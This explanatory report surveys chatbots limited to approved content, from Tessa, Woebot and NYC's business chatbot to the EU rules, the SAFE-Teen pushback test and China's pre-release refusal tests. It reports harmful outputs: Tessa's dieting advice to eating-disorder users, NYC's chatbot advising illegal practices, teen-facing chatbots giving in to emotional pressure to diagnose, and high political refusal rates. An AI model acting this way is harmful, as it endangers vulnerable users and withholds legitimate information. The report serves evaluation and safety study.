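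A chatbot can recover some of the lost answers if it explains what is missing. Ko and colleagues tested this on 26 of their trap questions, each of which lacked an input or left a convention unclear. A scripted user supplied the missing detail when the system asked for it. VerifiQuant then reached the right answer 73% of the time, and the model with the checks in its instructions did so 69% of the time. Neither gave a wrong number after the user replied.

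## What happened when chatbots were limited to approved content

Laboratory tests measure a chatbot as its developers built it. After its public release, suppliers may change it and users say things nobody planned for. Both happened with Tessa, a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders.

### Tessa

Psychologists wrote the chatbot Tessa's replies by adapting an online prevention programme. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, funded the work, and a company now called Cass ran the software. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tessa reduced young women's concerns about their weight and shape in a randomised trial.

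Tessa's prewritten replies caused trouble long before it could generate its own. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a review of up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. When Tessa asked people what made them feel good about themselves, one replied that they hated their appearance and had no friends. Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user said they had felt best about their body when they were underweight and could see their bones, and Tessa called it "awesome" that they could remember feeling confident. An expert who read either reply without the user's message would probably have approved it.

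The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. It also used software that classified comments as positive or negative, so that Tessa could match its replies to them. Reviewers found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 lines of comments received after 10 March 2020. The team spent at most 60 hours over six months reading transcripts, and found faults that nobody had noticed when approving the script.

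*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* cites the "great qualities" reply as evidence that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it used AI to judge the tone of comments. This seems to get the cause backwards, because the reply came from a script that praised everyone, and the AI was part of the fix.

In 2022 Cass added a feature that let Tessa generate new answers. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023). NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had told NEDA about the change and that it would not have agreed. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, she said the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming".

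In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it helped people with eating disorders. Tessa told her she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa offline less than 24 hours later. The charity was also closing its helpline, which had run for more than 20 years. As far as Sharp and colleagues know, nobody has offered Tessa to the public since.

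An earlier warning came in October 2022, when Tessa told the head of another charity to choose fruit over an "unhealthy snack" such as a bag of chips. Rauws said this text was prewritten, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, denied that her team had written it. A claim library that recorded who approved each reply, and when, would have settled the dispute.

### Chatbots that kept to their scripts

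JEM, an eating disorder chatbot developed at Monash University in Australia, still uses only prewritten conversations. Sharp and colleagues surveyed 230 users from its first six months in Australia and in Canada, and 92% said they had found the information they wanted. Users reported no harm from the chatbot. But the survey was optional, and JEM had more than 8,000 sessions in those months, so many dissatisfied users may have left without answering it.

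When JEM can't match a message to a reply, it says that it is a simple bot, points to its menu and gives contact details for crisis services. *Implementation of Anxiety UK's Ask Anxia Chatbot Service* records that in 2021 the charity deleted some friendly prewritten replies because the chatbot was using them to answer sensitive messages. Anxiety UK also took an approach similar to JEM's by letting the chatbot say that it didn't know how to answer.

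The best-known example in banking is Erica, Bank of America's customer assistant. Bank of America (2025) says Erica answers millions of questions from a library of more than 700 responses, and that more than 98% of users find the information they need. The bank doesn't explain how it measures this, so the figure could easily include customers who gave up and phoned a branch. Still, a short list of responses probably suits banking better than medicine, because so many bank customers ask the same questions about balances and payments.

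In American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, Bank of America's technology chief, Hari Gopalkrishnan, compares using a large language model for customers' questions to hunting a mouse with an elephant gun. The bank has been more willing to give generative AI to its staff. In July, it announced that it had added the technology to an assistant that more than 18,000 employees use while serving customers (Bank of America, 2026). An employee can discard a bad suggestion before the customer hears it.

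A drug company's chatbot had much more trouble. Koman, Fauvelle and colleagues (2020), in *Physicians' Perceptions of the Use of a Chatbot for Information Seeking*, tested a pilot version that took all its information about one drug from French regulators' official documents. The paper doesn't name the company, though one author worked at Sanofi. Ten French doctors asked the chatbot 52 questions in 2018. It answered 7 on the first try and another 17 after a further question, leaving 28 unanswered.

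Only eight of the doctors' questions fell outside the chatbot's topics, so most of the failures came from misinterpreted wording. A current language model would probably match many more questions to the right text. But it would not make the answers more specific, and the doctors also complained that these were clear and trustworthy but too general to help with a patient. As one put it, "The only inconvenience is that it is not the answer I was looking for."

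### Woebot

Woebot was an app that taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people notice and challenge unhelpful thoughts. People at the company wrote its replies in advance. In 2023 the company tested having a language model write some of them instead.

Campellone, Flom and colleagues, in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, randomly assigned 160 adults to use either the scripted or the generative version of Woebot for two weeks. When the chatbot summed up a user's problem and asked whether it had understood, users of the generative version said yes 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted version. Satisfaction was about the same in both groups.

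In the generative version, software checked each user message for signs of danger and for attempts to change the subject before the language model could receive it. The model had instructions not to diagnose or give medical advice, and another check looked for banned words in its reply before the user saw it. Company staff later read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules. They found four undesirable replies, including one that told someone with a hangover that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories".

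The trial found no failures in 2,207 replies, which is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 740. Everyone who judged the replies worked for the company. Even so, the trial is good evidence that a model can write its own sentences without often breaking simple rules in a narrow programme with several layers of checks.

The company never released that version. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported that the app would close on 30 June 2025. Aguilar's *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025) reports that Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorisation. These were a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI, and when it did, the FDA had given no guidance on how to test products based on language models. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating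 Generative AI in Mental Health* also points to a growing preference for generative systems. Woebot faced regulatory costs and competition from chatbots that had never sought authorisation, even though its replies were all written in advance.

### Chatbots that answer from official web pages

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners follow the law. It used Microsoft's AI and drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages, so officials had approved the pages but not the answers generated from them. The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that the chatbot told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and shops that they could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city.

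The chatbot also said landlords didn't have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Ten Markup staff members separately asked about this, and all got the same wrong answer. The city added stronger warnings and left the chatbot running. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down to save money.

The British government was more cautious with GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using the government's website. In *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the Government Digital Service reported that nearly 70% of early users found the answers useful, but that accuracy fell short of what people expect from GOV.UK. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the government's name, so an official source can make a wrong answer more dangerous.

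In November 2024 the government began a larger trial with up to 15,000 business users, after adding software to block questions the chatbot shouldn't answer. It later said it would put the chatbot in its GOV.UK phone app.

In a small study, *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that answers university students' questions from policy documents. Three people rated its answers from 0 to 2 for whether the documents supported them and, separately, for whether they were correct. On ten questions about postponing an exam, the chatbot scored the maximum 2 for support but 1.37 for correctness. Its language model was very small, so a stronger one would probably do better.

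### Air Canada's responsibility for its chatbot

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The reply linked to a page on Air Canada's website with the correct policy, which ruled out giving the discount after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia.

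Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. In February 2024 a tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the answer may have come from a faulty script or from a language model, but the tribunal didn't need to know which to decide the case. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was trivial for an airline, but the ruling gives companies a reason to keep their chatbots consistent with their approved text. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the ruling would do less for someone who couldn't prove what a chatbot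 had said.

### How EU law treats each design

In the EU, a chatbot's design affects how much its developer must prove before release. *Reaching the last mile?* examines this for a chatbot that supports people after a stroke. If the chatbot has a medical purpose, EU law puts it in a risk class from I (lowest) to III (highest). The developer can certify a Class I device without outside review, but for Class IIa and above, an outside body reviews the clinical evidence and quality controls. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa.

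| Design | What the developer can check in advance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed if-then script | Every reply | Doesn't apply, even to a medical device |
| Retrieval from approved documents | The documents, and how well the search finds the right passage | Applies |
| Free generation by a language model | Only a sample of possible replies | Applies |

Under the AI Act, an AI system in Class IIa or above also counts as high-risk, which adds duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties for medical devices until August 2028. The Act starts to apply if a developer adds machine learning to a scripted chatbot. Cass's upgrade to Tessa would have had that effect.

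These rules give developers a strong financial reason to use approved content. Prof. Valmed, a chatbot that retrieves its answers from a controlled database, has obtained a Class IIb certificate for supporting decisions on diagnosis and treatment. *Reaching the last mile?* reports no known certificate for a purely generative chatbot. Approved content also makes later changes cheaper, at least in Class I, where the developer usually only has to update its documents. A substantial change to a higher-class device typically needs another outside review.

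The rules can also push a developer to make a chatbot say less. A chatbot that tells the public that a drooping face and a weak arm may indicate a stroke is probably only giving information. One designed to assess a user's own symptoms and tell them to get emergency care would be more useful to someone having a stroke, but it may count as a medical device.

A developer can also avoid the device rules by not claiming a medical purpose. *Reaching the last mile?* cites a survey of 1,055 customised health chatbots, none of which had regulatory approval in the EU, the United States or Australia in September 2024. Yet 59% presented themselves as medical experts. The pressure to use approved content therefore falls mainly on developers who want hospitals to adopt their product.

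American regulators have also favoured a design in which the language model does not make medical decisions. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes UpDoc, a diabetes app that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Patients talk to a language model, but a fixed algorithm calculates their insulin doses under a plan set by their doctor.

### Whether general-purpose chatbots hold a limit when users push back

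A general-purpose chatbot has no list of approved content, so its limits have to hold when a user argues against them. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations about mental health and related problems. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, and a language model played a teenager aged 13 to 17.

When a chatbot set a limit, such as declining to diagnose the teenager, the researchers copied the conversation up to that point. The teenager accepted the limit in one copy and used emotional pressure to keep asking in another. Another language model then judged whether the chatbot had failed any of 22 safety criteria. The researchers ran every scenario with and without a standing instruction that told the chatbot it was talking to a teenager and should put safety first.

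| What the chatbot should avoid | Rise in failure rate after pushback, without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a mental health condition | 11.8 points | 9.9 points |
| Giving medication advice | 9.7 points | 7.7 points |
| Diagnosing a medical condition | 7.3 points | 4.5 points |
| Helping with substance misuse | 11.9 points | 4.0 points |

Even with the instruction, the chatbots often failed these tests. They gave a mental health diagnosis in 60% of the cases where that criterion applied. This figure overstates how often they would fail in a typical conversation, because a chatbot failed a case if it failed in any version of the scenario. The rise after pushback is better evidence of the effect of persistence, since everything before the teenager's reply was identical.

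The instruction worked best on behaviour that it specifically discouraged. It told chatbots to avoid making teenagers emotionally dependent on them, and failures of that kind fell from 54% to 15%. Mock and colleagues don't mention a ban on diagnosis in their description of the instruction, so the test doesn't show how well current chatbots would obey one. Woebot's generative version had such a ban and obeyed it, but its users were adults in a structured programme, and nobody kept pressing it to break the ban.

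The judging adds some uncertainty. The judge matched the clinicians' majority view 91% of the time, but many of those decisions were only about whether a criterion applied. Agreement on the quality of the replies was moderate and was measured on just 58 judgements. Still, overall failure rates without the instruction varied widely, from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so developers have considerable control over the failure rate.

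A developer who wants a chatbot to keep to approved claims should test it in the same way, with users who keep asking after it declines, because a single question would miss many of these failures.

### China's tests before release

China has the largest system of official control over what chatbots tell people. Since August 2023, companies whose chatbots could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering them to the public. Hundreds of services have done so.

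A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set out the tests since November 2025. It lists 31 risks, and companies must build sets of questions that cover them. Officials also put their own questions to a chatbot before they let it launch. The main thresholds are:

| Test | Minimum number of questions in the set | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers across all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
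| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot should not refuse | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The questions a chatbot should refuse include requests for content that incites people to overthrow the state or promotes terrorism. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and a cap on refusals prevents a company from passing by blocking every sensitive subject. A Western regulator could use the same kind of cap to limit the chilling effect of its own rules. But the cap only limits how often the chatbot refuses, so a reply that repeats the official line would pass.

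The effects on political answers seem large. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot about 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3% of the time. When the Chinese models did answer, they tended to give shorter and less accurate replies. The pre-release tests may not explain the whole difference, because developers also train Chinese models on text from an internet that the state already censors. The models in the study also predate the current standard.

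Some of the 31 risks would be familiar to a consumer regulator, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and, for services such as medical information, seriously inaccurate content. But the first group on the list is content that violates "core socialist values", and a true statement can do that. A Chinese company could lose permission to run its chatbot if the chatbot accurately described how soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989. The FDA or the FTC would have no reason to object to that answer, because it doesn't cost buyers money or lead anyone to take the wrong medicine.

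China has shown that a government can make companies test chatbots against thousands of questions before release without stopping new launches. The method would work just as well with questions about drug doses, but a 90% pass mark would be far too low. The regulator would also have to publish its questions or its reasons so that outsiders could check whether the approved answers were true.
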